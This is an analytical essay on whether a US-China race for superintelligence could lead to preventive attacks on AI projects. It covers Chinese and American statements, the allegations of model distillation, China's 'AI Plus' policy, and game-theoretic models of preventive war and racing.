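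Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. He thought a dictator could replace soldiers and police with loyal machines and so remove the threat of coups and rebellions, which have helped bring down past dictatorships. Like Amodei, he bases his argument mainly on what a dictatorship could do with the technology. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite him among writers who believe the first state to build superintelligence could take over the world.

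Neither man has to show that China's leaders are planning world rule today. A government that wanted only a modest lead could become more ambitious once it found that it could control its rivals easily and permanently. This is a good reason to worry about what a Chinese lead might become, but it applies to any government that might get such power.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's (2026) most recent major essay, proposes slowing AI development in three steps. The last is coordination with authoritarian governments, so he thinks some agreement with China may be possible. He still opposes Chinese leadership in AI, which he wrote "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that he wants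 democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

### Chinese claims about American aims

Beijing responded to that essay within two days. China's Commerce Ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The ministry also accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry" after American security agencies complained that Chinese companies were distilling US models. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global cooperation on AI.

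In an essay that KNBA quotes, Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten "our political, institutional, and ideological security". Citing the capabilities of American companies' systems, he wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He also accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Chen fears that a foreign power could use AI to undermine the Party's hold on China, though he does not predict permanent American rule. Amodei and Aschenbrenner have a similar worry about American democracy.

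Global Times, the Party newspaper that condemned the CNAS study, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and interviewed three Chinese researchers about it. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so its chief executive has a commercial reason to want restrictions on them. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

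American sources offer plenty of support for the Chinese case. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies will achieve "predominance" in powerful AI, which would let it contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI. He wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also describes, without clearly endorsing, the view that autocracy will no longer be an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. A Chinese Communist Party official who read this could reasonably conclude that some influential Americans want to end the Party's rule.

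American officials are usually less specific, but they also describe AI as a contest to win. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

The weak point in the Commerce Ministry's argument is that Amodei does not speak for the US government. Stan notes that the ministry treated a personal blog post as though it were White House policy. Trump attacked calls for his administration to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could help China. His administration maintains controls on the most advanced chips, but it has been open to selling China some powerful ones, such as Nvidia's H200, and has held back from sanctioning Chinese companies over distillation, according to NDTV. A government determined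 to dominate China through AI would probably be stricter. Still, Trump and Amodei agree that China must not catch up, and that may matter more to Beijing than their disagreement.

### From wanting to lead to wanting to control

Both sides tend to treat a wish to lead in AI as evidence of a wish to control others. A government may want the lead for economic growth or prestige, or to avoid depending on foreign technology. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told KNBA that China and the United States each want "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". A government with that goal could spend as much on chips as one that wanted to dominate the world.

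Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. A slightly better model does not obviously lead to military domination, given how much wars also depend on factories, energy, logistics and allies. These doubts about what AI can do also affect motives, because a government that does not expect AI to make domination possible has little reason to plan for it.

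Another problem is inferring aggression abroad from repression at home. *The Adolescence of Technology* concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI, and *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Amodei, calls it strange to build weapons for the US government on that basis. Amodei could reply that a government with a record of repression is more likely to abuse power over foreigners if it gets that power. That may justify precautions, but it does not show that the Party is seeking such power, because a government can be brutal at home and still be cautious abroad.

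Amodei's preference for democracies has a similar gap. He notes that they normally have safeguards to stop their armies and intelligence agencies from turning against their own citizens, and worries that AI could weaken these. Because the safeguards were designed to protect citizens, they would do little to reassure China's government if an American-led coalition achieved the predominance he wants.

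*Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". Chinese companies often release their model weights, which fits poorly with a plan for monopoly, since a state that wanted to rule through AI would have good reason to keep its best systems secret. Anthropic replies that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open release. There are also signs that China is not racing towards superintelligence at all.

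The evidence that China wants to dominate is therefore uneven. Doshi makes a serious case that its leaders want to be the leading power in Asia and gain much more influence elsewhere, and AI is clearly part of that ambition. The claim that they want permanent control over the United States rests mostly on guesses about what they would do with capabilities nobody has yet. The Chinese claim about Washington has the same weakness, although export controls show the United States is willing to restrict China's development now. Whether either government would accept equal limits on AI would be a better test of its aims than its spending or slogans.

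### Capturing AI instead of destroying it

A rival that hopes to rule through AI needs a system that works, so it would usually prefer to capture the leader's assets, whereas destroying them would be enough for a rival that only feared the leader's AI. For example, Amodei mentions that undemocratic governments that host large data centres, often for companies from democratic countries, could seize the buildings and use the AI systems running inside them.

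Copying is easier than seizing buildings, and there is more evidence of it. China's Commerce Ministry called the American accusations of distillation groundless and said that many AI companies use the method, according to KNBA. If the accusations are true, Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models. But a company that wants to sell a cheaper chatbot would also copy those models, as would a state that only wants to keep up.

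Theft alone would not make a rival dominant, because the leader would still have the original. In the earlier example, if B steals the weights of A's new system, the two states are roughly level. To dominate, B would still have to pull ahead on its own or disable A's copy. A rival seeking dominance might therefore steal first and sabotage afterwards, while one that only wanted to stop the project could begin with sabotage.

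B would also need enough chips to run what it stole. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China could therefore run far fewer copies of a stolen model than its American owner, and would develop a successor more slowly. Chinese companies can rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, but the United States could try to cut off that access in a crisis. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so its factories would be much more valuable to China. They are also much harder to capture intact, since an invasion could damage them and cut them off from the foreign companies that supply and service their machines.

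A rival that seeks dominance could still decide to destroy if capture looked impossible. It would most like to have the best AI alone, but its worst outcome would be for the leader to have it alone. Suppose a rival, B, cannot steal the system of the leader, A, or has too few chips to use it, and A will finish in four months. B might then bomb A's data centres to keep its own chance of winning, even though it would rather have owned them.

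## The view that rivals want to keep up and avoid being dominated

A rival that lets the leader finish first may still do well if it can quickly copy and use the result. On this view, a trailing power would rather learn from the leader than attack it, and it wants strength mainly so that nobody can give it orders. Most of the evidence concerns China and comes from its industrial policy, its companies' heavy use of American models, and what its leaders tell their own people.

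### The fast follower

Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, points out that China's leaders might not want to stop American AI. They might prefer a "fast follower" strategy, in which they let American companies reach AGI first and expect China to make better use of it. Chinese spies would still try to steal the research, but sabotage would harm China too because it would delay the work China hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether the US government could control and use an AGI built by a private American company.

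The strategy works only if putting AI to use takes much longer than copying it. Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrived. Suppose A finishes its system at the start of 2030 and needs four years to get it into its factories, ministries and army. B copies the system six months later and needs only three years. B is ready in the middle of 2033, half a year before A. If *d* is B's delay in getting the system, and *a* and *b* are the times the two states need to absorb it, B benefits fully first when

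*d* < *a* − *b*

The numbers are invented, but they show why a state with better factories could be somewhat late and still finish no later than its rival. With a delay as long as 18 months, however, B would finish six months after A.

James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, gives a reason to think that absorption matters this much. He suspects that AGI's most important military effects will come from making a country's defence industry far more efficient, which probably depends more on its society and government than on its AI. However, some capabilities would not need to be absorbed first. A system that could break into foreign networks might be useful on the day A finished it, and if A used it to disable B's AI project, B would never get to carry out its plan.

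### What Beijing rewards

If China's leaders were following this strategy, they would probably spend heavily on using AI, and their main AI programme does focus mostly on its use. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set out the "AI Plus" (人工智能+) initiative in August 2025 in a directive to every province and ministry. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, including uses such as farm machinery, medical diagnosis, care for the elderly and disaster warnings. The target "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) is over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Officials who have to meet targets like these have more reason to put AI in factories than to fund a long-shot attempt at superintelligence.

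The directive promises government funding, public procurement and "patient capital", meaning investment that can wait years for a return. It also encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. A later plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises and for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

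An opinion article in the South China Morning Post noted that the AI Plus directive stops short of pursuing AGI, but argued that its attention to basic capabilities showed ambitions well beyond immediate applications. The State Council does ask for breakthroughs in AI chips, very large computing clusters and new kinds of model, and it wants officials to get better at using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, sees AI Plus as a continuation of China's 2017 AI plan. China may therefore be following for now while it prepares to lead.

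Chinese companies are more open about wanting AGI, and they sound much like their American competitors. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as his company's goal too. These are the companies' ambitions and not necessarily the government's plans, but Beijing has let the companies continue and would benefit if they succeeded. So the evidence from industrial policy shows that China's government puts adoption first, but not that it would turn down AGI if a Chinese company built it.

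### Copying and theft

There is a lot of evidence that Chinese developers learn from American models, although much of it comes from accusers with something to gain. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed account so far, alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says the companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks.

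Anthropic says it identified the companies, and in some cases particular researchers, from internet addresses and other account data. Few outsiders can check this, and Anthropic used the episode to argue for tighter export controls on chips. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long dispute over the line between fraud and normal industry practice.

Two details suggest what these companies, and perhaps their government, want. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that copies new models this way needs Anthropic's data centres to keep running, and a Chinese attack on them would interrupt its work. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and Party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects.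 If that is right, part of the copying served political control in China.

The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the accusation in a joint advisory in September 2026. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, the agencies said that DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker charge than saying the government directed the extraction. Anthropic has since reported further attacks from seven laboratories in China, all aimed at models it had already made generally available, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

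Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. This evidence does not depend on American companies or agencies. Companies had written software to automate distillation, and some used OpenAI's models to prepare training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, which fits the fast-follower strategy. But a government can promote distillation without asking anyone to break an American company's rules.

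Chinese officials dispute the label more than the practice. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry defended distillation as common, accused Washington of a double standard, and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". At least one such case has been reported. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) repeats a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model.

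Nobody, however, defends stealing secrets as normal practice. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers while secretly setting up an AI company in China. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. The case is therefore better evidence that American AI secrets are worth stealing than that Beijing has a plan to steal them.

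Copying has limits as a national strategy. The Straits Times notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. Distillation also works only on models that American companies let customers use. If a company kept its best system to itself, a follower would have to steal it, develop something similar or do without.

### What Chinese leaders say they want

A trailing state may copy because it has no better option, so its conduct towards American laboratories reveals little about what it would do once it caught up. Some scholars therefore look to its wider aims. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan 2025), an article in the journal *International Security*, draws on 12,000 articles from *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. It also draws on speeches by other senior officials and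 on *Qiushi*, the magazine in which the Party announces its latest policies.

They used computer-assisted text analysis to track how China's stated goals changed over time, with particular attention to three phrases. Two of these can sound threatening: "struggle" (斗争) and "rise of the East, decline of the West" (东升西降). The third is reassuring: "no intention to replace the United States" (无意取代美国). Kang and colleagues conclude that China is a status quo power, more concerned with the stability of its regime than with expansion. They call its aims unambiguous, enduring and limited:

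- China's aims are unambiguous because its leaders keep returning to the same concerns: borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. They rarely mention global leadership, and they do not present Chinese socialism as a model for other countries.
- They are enduring because almost every major issue that China cares about today dates back at least to the nineteenth century. Xi did not create any of its core interests.
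- They are limited because China's claims have stayed the same or moved towards settlement while its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

The last finding is the most important for AI. Doshi argues that China's ambitions grew as American power seemed to weaken, and many theories of international relations predict that states want more as they grow stronger. But if Kang and colleagues are right, a China that caught up in AI might well stop there. Da Wei, a scholar at Tsinghua University, has expressed a similar view. In *What Does China Want?*, a podcast interview with the three researchers, Kuo (2025) quotes him as doubting that China is "so eager to replace the U.S." as the world's leading country. Da also doubts that China is able to, and a state that holds back because it is too weak may not hold back if it grows stronger.

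*International Security* published four letters criticizing the article in 2026. In *The Challenges of Asking "What China Wants"*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) welcomes the challenge to the usual view but objects that the data show only "what China says it wants". Kang and colleagues accept that they cannot know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but reply that Chinese schools teach these statements to children, so the statements must at least be what Beijing wants its people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones answers that a government may not believe what it wants its people to believe.

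Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article that defends the study, argues that even insincere statements matter. A government that has told 1.4 billion people for years that it does not seek hegemony will suffer politically if it visibly does. The harm may be modest, since the Party controls the newspapers and schoolbooks through which it would explain the change. One Pekingnology reader raised a more difficult objection, that rising powers have rarely announced that they wanted hegemony. Imperial Japan, for example, described its conquests as a "co-prosperity sphere" that would resist Western imperialism. If China would talk about peace whether or not it sought hegemony, such talk is weak evidence of its intentions.

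Another letter, by Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, criticises the article's method of counting how often a term appears. According to a summary of *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), this can miss important evidence because Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms. For example, a search for "the United States" would miss Chen Yixin's complaint about "certain nations" that use their lead in AI to hold back others. Doshi and colleagues also include the argument that China has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have not changed, and that the article seriously overlooks China's clashes with its neighbours.

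In *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations, international relations lecturer Minran Liu writes that Doshi's letter accuses the three researchers of cherry-picking evidence and treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Liu takes this criticism seriously but directs it back at the critics. Liu argues that they can read almost anything China does as a sign of ambition, including its fear of containment, and asks what evidence would change their minds.

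The critics are probably right that official texts cannot settle what China would do with much greater power. The study is more convincing on what China's leaders already care about, which is regime survival and control over places they regard as Chinese, including Taiwan. A state with those priorities might be happy to remain second in AI for a long time, but it would be very sensitive to an AI lead that endangered the Party's rule.

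### What could turn a follower into an attacker

A government considering an attack compares it with the future it expects if it does nothing. Kreps and colleagues cite Mueller's example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought their other prospects were desperate. Anything that makes staying behind in AI look hopeless would therefore make sabotage more attractive to a rival, even if the rival's aims stayed the same.

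Losing access to American chips has not had this effect so far. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and announced further limits on 16 November 2026. China has responded by supporting its own chipmakers, and its developers have used distillation to save computing power. The comparison with Japan is also limited, because Japan's oil stocks shrank every month after the American embargo of 1941. The chips already in Chinese data centres keep working for years, so a chip ban slows a follower but gives it time to look for alternatives.

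Losing access to the models could matter more, because it would remove part of China's reason not to harm American laboratories. The September advisory urged US companies to detect distillation and alter their models' answers to make copying less useful. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had threatened sanctions against Chinese firms whose distillation amounted to theft. China's Commerce Ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Chen and Li. The ministry did not specify the measures, and trade restrictions seem much more likely than sabotage. But if legal and semi-legal copying became impossible, spying inside the laboratories would become more valuable, and spies with access to a network can often damage it.

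American policymakers therefore face a trade-off in restricting distillation. Anthropic reasonably argues that distillation weakens export controls and spreads dangerous capabilities without the original safeguards. But every measure that stops a rival from copying American models also gives it less reason to want those models to survive.

A sudden widening of the gap would undermine the fast-follower strategy. If AI systems sped up their own development, a copy that arrived six months late might be far out of date, and B's advantage in absorbing the technology would no longer make up for the delay. Mueller expects outsiders to find progress towards AGI hard to track, so a false report of a breakthrough could have much the same effect as a true one. He advises a leader with an insecure rival not to exaggerate what AGI can do, but admits that American companies and investors have strong reasons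 to exaggerate and that the US government has a fairly small voice in comparison.

Evidence that the leader meant to use its advantage would probably be the most dangerous of these changes, because it would alarm even a state with no wish to lead. If Kang and colleagues are right about China's priorities, the clearest warnings for Beijing would be American use of AI to weaken the Party's control at home or to decide the future of Taiwan. Mueller also notes that a state that already had AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its lead. A follower that expected such an attack would have a reason to strike first, even if it had been satisfied with second place.

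These changes are more dangerous together. B could tolerate a six-month gap with A for years, as long as it could buy or copy most of what A made and did not think A was trying to overthrow its government. B would find the same gap much harder to accept if A had just cut off its chip supply, stopped selling its models and begun to talk about changing B's regime.

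## When a preventive attack pays: the game theory

An attack on a data centre destroys something valuable and could start a war that does far more damage to both countries. If B, the trailing state, could gain something by fighting, A, the leading state, could in principle hand it over peacefully and spare them both the damage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments that understand this still sometimes fail to reach a deal. Much of the later theory of preventive war builds on his answer, and several researchers have applied it to AI.

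### The commitment problem

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses two imaginary countries to illustrate the usual logic of a deal. If Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville, they can split whatever they are arguing over roughly 80 to 20, and each does better than by going to war.

Fearon gives two main reasons why such a deal might fail. The first is that each government knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has a reason to lie about them. For example, A might exaggerate its progress in AI to win concessions, or hide it to avoid an attack. The second is that governments cannot always bind themselves to keep a deal. Fearon traces preventive war to this commitment problem rather than to the growth of one state's power itself.

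Suppose that A and B disagree about matters worth 100 points in total. B has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. Fighting is then worth 50 points to B and 30 to A, so a permanent settlement that gave B 55 and A 45 would be better for both.

But A will finish a new AI system next year, and B's chance of winning a war will then fall to 10%. Before then, the two states can settle only 20 of the 100 points in dispute. A can give B all 20 now and promise it a fair share of the other 80. B could not enforce that promise next year, because it would gain 8 points on average from a war over the 80 and lose 10 fighting it. B expects 50 points from fighting now and only 20 from waiting, so it attacks.

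B attacks because, even if A sincerely intends to keep its promise, A's intentions could change once nothing forces it to do so. Neither government has made a mistake, since each knows the other's strength and knows that the war will waste 20 points.

Whether B attacks depends on how far its chance of winning would fall. If A's new system would cut that chance only to 55%, B could still threaten war next year and be sure of at least 34 of the remaining 80 points. Waiting would then be worth up to 54 points, so B would keep the peace. With these numbers, B attacks only if its chance would fall below 50%. Speed matters too, because if the same fall took twenty years, A could compensate B a little each year while B was still strong enough to insist on it.

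Robert Powell worked out the general condition in 2006. As *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) restates it, a large enough shift of power leads the declining state to attack unless it would lose more from the fighting than it expects to lose by waiting. A state is "declining" if it is losing power relative to the other, even if its economy is booming. If B would lose 45 points from the fighting instead of 10, attacking today would be worth 15 to B, less than the 20 it can get by waiting, so B would accept its decline.

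*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* also discusses two costly responses that stop short of war. The declining state can put up trade barriers, or it can engage in "hassling", which means harming the rising state enough to slow its rise. Covert sabotage of a training run would be a form of hassling. In the paper's model, trade barriers do not affect the shift of power, but they shrink the gains the two states divide, which may make war less tempting.

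*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's causes create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, and that the commitment problem is the more serious. This seems right if progress is sudden. Better spying or inspections could show B how close A was to finishing, but B still would not know how A would behave afterwards.

### A rule for attacking

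B's decision can be reduced to four quantities:

- *V* is B's loss if A dominates it.
- *q* is the chance that A gains a decisive advantage and uses it against B.
- *s* is the share of that danger that an attack would remove.
- *c* is the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of escalation.

If B does nothing, its expected loss is *q* × *V*. If it attacks, it pays *c* and still faces whatever danger the attack did not remove, which is (1 − *s*) × *q* × *V*. Attacking is better than doing nothing when

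*s* × *q* × *V* > *c*

Take *V* = 100, *c* = 20 and *q* = 0.25 as an illustration. An attack that removed the whole danger (*s* = 1) would save B an expected 25 points at a cost of 20, so it would pay. An attack that removed half the danger (*s* = 0.5) would save only 12.5 points, and B would do better to hold back. The break-even point is *s* = 0.8. It changes quickly as B becomes more or less afraid of A:

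| Chance of domination (*q*) | Expected loss if B does nothing | Smallest share of the danger an attack must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | No attack pays |
| 0.25 | 25 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 25% |

The loss in the rule covers only what B already has, not conquests or the benefits of leading in AI, so a state that seeks only security can satisfy the rule and attack. A dominance-seeking state would also count whatever it hoped to gain by taking the lead. If it valued the lead at 40 points and thought an attack would give it a 25% chance of taking it, that would add 10 points. The half-effective attack would then be worth 22.5 points, enough for the dominance-seeking state to attack, while a security-seeking state in the same position would refrain.

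The chance *q* combines two judgements. B might think there is a 50% chance that A's system will give it a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that A would then use that advantage against B, which makes *q* 0.25. If A could persuade B that the second chance was only 25%, *q* would fall to 0.125 and even a perfectly effective attack would no longer be worthwhile for B. A does not have to remove B's suspicion entirely, though the commitment problem makes it hard to reduce.

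Much of the cost *c* may come from disasters that B thinks unlikely. If B regards a nuclear war as five times as bad as domination, a 4% chance that its attack would start one is enough to make *c* equal to 20. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might take that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

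The rule also shows why a state might sabotage a project but never bomb it. Suppose B would lose 5 points by launching a covert cyberattack that removes 30% of the danger, and 60 points by launching a missile strike that removes 90%. With *q* = 0.25, the cyberattack saves B 7.5 points and is worthwhile, but the missile strike saves only 22.5 and is not. B would prefer missiles to the cyberattack only if it put *q* above about 0.92, meaning it was almost certain that A was about to dominate it.

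Even when an attack is better for B than doing nothing, another option may be better still. Suppose B could negotiate limits on A's project that cut *q* from 0.25 to 0.1, in exchange for concessions worth 3 points. B's expected loss would then be 13, compared with 20 for a fully effective attack and 25 for doing nothing.

B may also do better by waiting until it knows more. If it attacks today with *s* = 1, it gains a net 5 points. If it waits until its spies learn whether A really is about to dominate it, B attacks only in the one case in four in which it needs to. Waiting is better as long as the later attack would still remove more than 40% of the danger. But if A's system could defend itself as soon as it was finished, a later attack might achieve nothing, and B would have to act on poor information.

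The disagreement about MAIM is partly about these quantities. If sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think, *s* is high and *c* is low. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, which implies that *s* is low and *c* is high.

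### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most thorough study of when states would make such an attack. It identifies the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and considers how AGI might affect them in three scenarios, but it does not put numbers into a formula.

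Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*. One is the nature of the expected shift in power, such as how large and lasting it would be. Two others are how well the available preventive measures would work and what they would cost, which correspond to *s* and *c* in the attack rule. The last is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands from the rival once it is stronger.

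A state that believes war is inevitable will see less to lose by attacking now, because peace today no longer spares it the full losses of a war. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that it will have to fight A later anyway and lose the same 20 points. If attacking now replaced that later war, B's expected loss would be only 10 points greater than if it waited. The attack that removed half the danger would then be worthwhile, though it was not when it added 20 points to B's losses.

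Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to cause explosive economic growth and give its owner decisive military advantages. The risk is greater still if leaders also expect these changes to come fast and the first state with AGI to keep its lead. A government would therefore have to hold several beliefs at once before it attacked. Clark emphasises how much depends on how fast AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces. If it spreads slowly, a trailing state can expect to catch up, much as the fast-follower strategy assumes.

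The most surprising finding is that a preventive attack is more likely to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader may be more tempted to strike than the trailing state, which is the focus of most of the debate about MAIM.

The commitment problem helps to explain this. Once A has AGI and B does not, A's relative power is about to decline, because B will probably build or copy the same system. B cannot credibly promise to use its future AGI peacefully. The variables Burdette and Demelash identify may also favour an attack by A more than one by B. A has already seen what AGI can do, so it has less doubt about what is at stake. It could use AGI to find weaknesses in B's networks, which raises *s*, and perhaps to defend itself against retaliation, which lowers *c*.

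For illustration, suppose A would lose 60 points if B caught up and turned hostile, and A thinks the chance of that is 50%. If attacking would set A back 10 points but remove 80% of the danger, it would reduce A's expected loss by 24 points, for a net gain of 14. A has less to lose than B had in the earlier example, but it would lose less by attacking.

However, A has good reasons to hold back. It can use its lead to get richer and strengthen its defences without attacking, and B's nuclear weapons may still work. The finding is also relative, so if war is unlikely in every scenario, an attack by A could be the most likely kind of war and still be unlikely.

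*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of the study, reached the same conclusions. In a passage that Clark quotes, it recommends protecting AI projects with "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that a few successful strikes could not stop them. This would lower *s*, and in the example above, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 is enough to make B hold back. But building such data centres takes years and rivals can watch it happen, so B might attack in 2028 if it expects A's data centres to be well protected by 2029.

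Clark concludes from the study that leaders who learn how powerful AI may become are better prepared for it but also more likely to consider a preventive attack. He does not think this settles whether researchers should inform leaders, but it makes the answer less obvious.

*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of another RAND paper on preventive action, notes that uncertainty about the technology can either increase or reduce the pressure to attack. A government that doubts AGI will matter has little reason to start a war over it, but one that cannot see how close its rival is to building it might attack early for fear of being too late.

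### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

Most formal models of the AI race are about how fast states develop AI and do not include the option of attacking another state. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries, exactly one of which will develop AGI. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between developing AI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means spending less on reducing risks.

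Let *H* be the value of finishing first, *L* the value of finishing second, and *k* a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. The cost *k* stands for disasters such as losing control of the system. When both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. When only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. With the invented values *H* = 100, *L* = 20, *x* = 0.25 and *k* = 10, the expected payoffs (country 1's first) are:

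| | Country 2 keeps to the baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to the baseline** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever

(0.5 − *x*) × (*H* − *L*) > *k*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, here 20 points. If *k* were above 20, a country would no longer want to accelerate while the other held back. It would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because it would then suffer the shared cost anyway. The countries would face a coordination problem, in which both want mutual restraint but each needs to be confident that the other will keep to it.

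Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably many rounds away and careful development brings good returns, because a country that cheats can lose years of those returns when the other starts accelerating too. This works only if each country can detect cheating.

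*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is a problem of trust and not a prisoner's dilemma. People who justify an American race for superintelligence often assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, the paper argues, racing greatly increases the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. In the model's terms, *k* is high enough for mutual restraint to be stable.

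War is therefore one of the harms of racing in Katzke and Futerman's argument, and Abraham and colleagues also include instability between great powers in *k*. But neither country in the RAND model can choose to attack. Suppose instead that either country could sabotage the other, shifting 25 percentage points of the chance of finishing first from its victim to itself. This would raise the attacker's payoff by 20 points and lower the victim's by the same amount.

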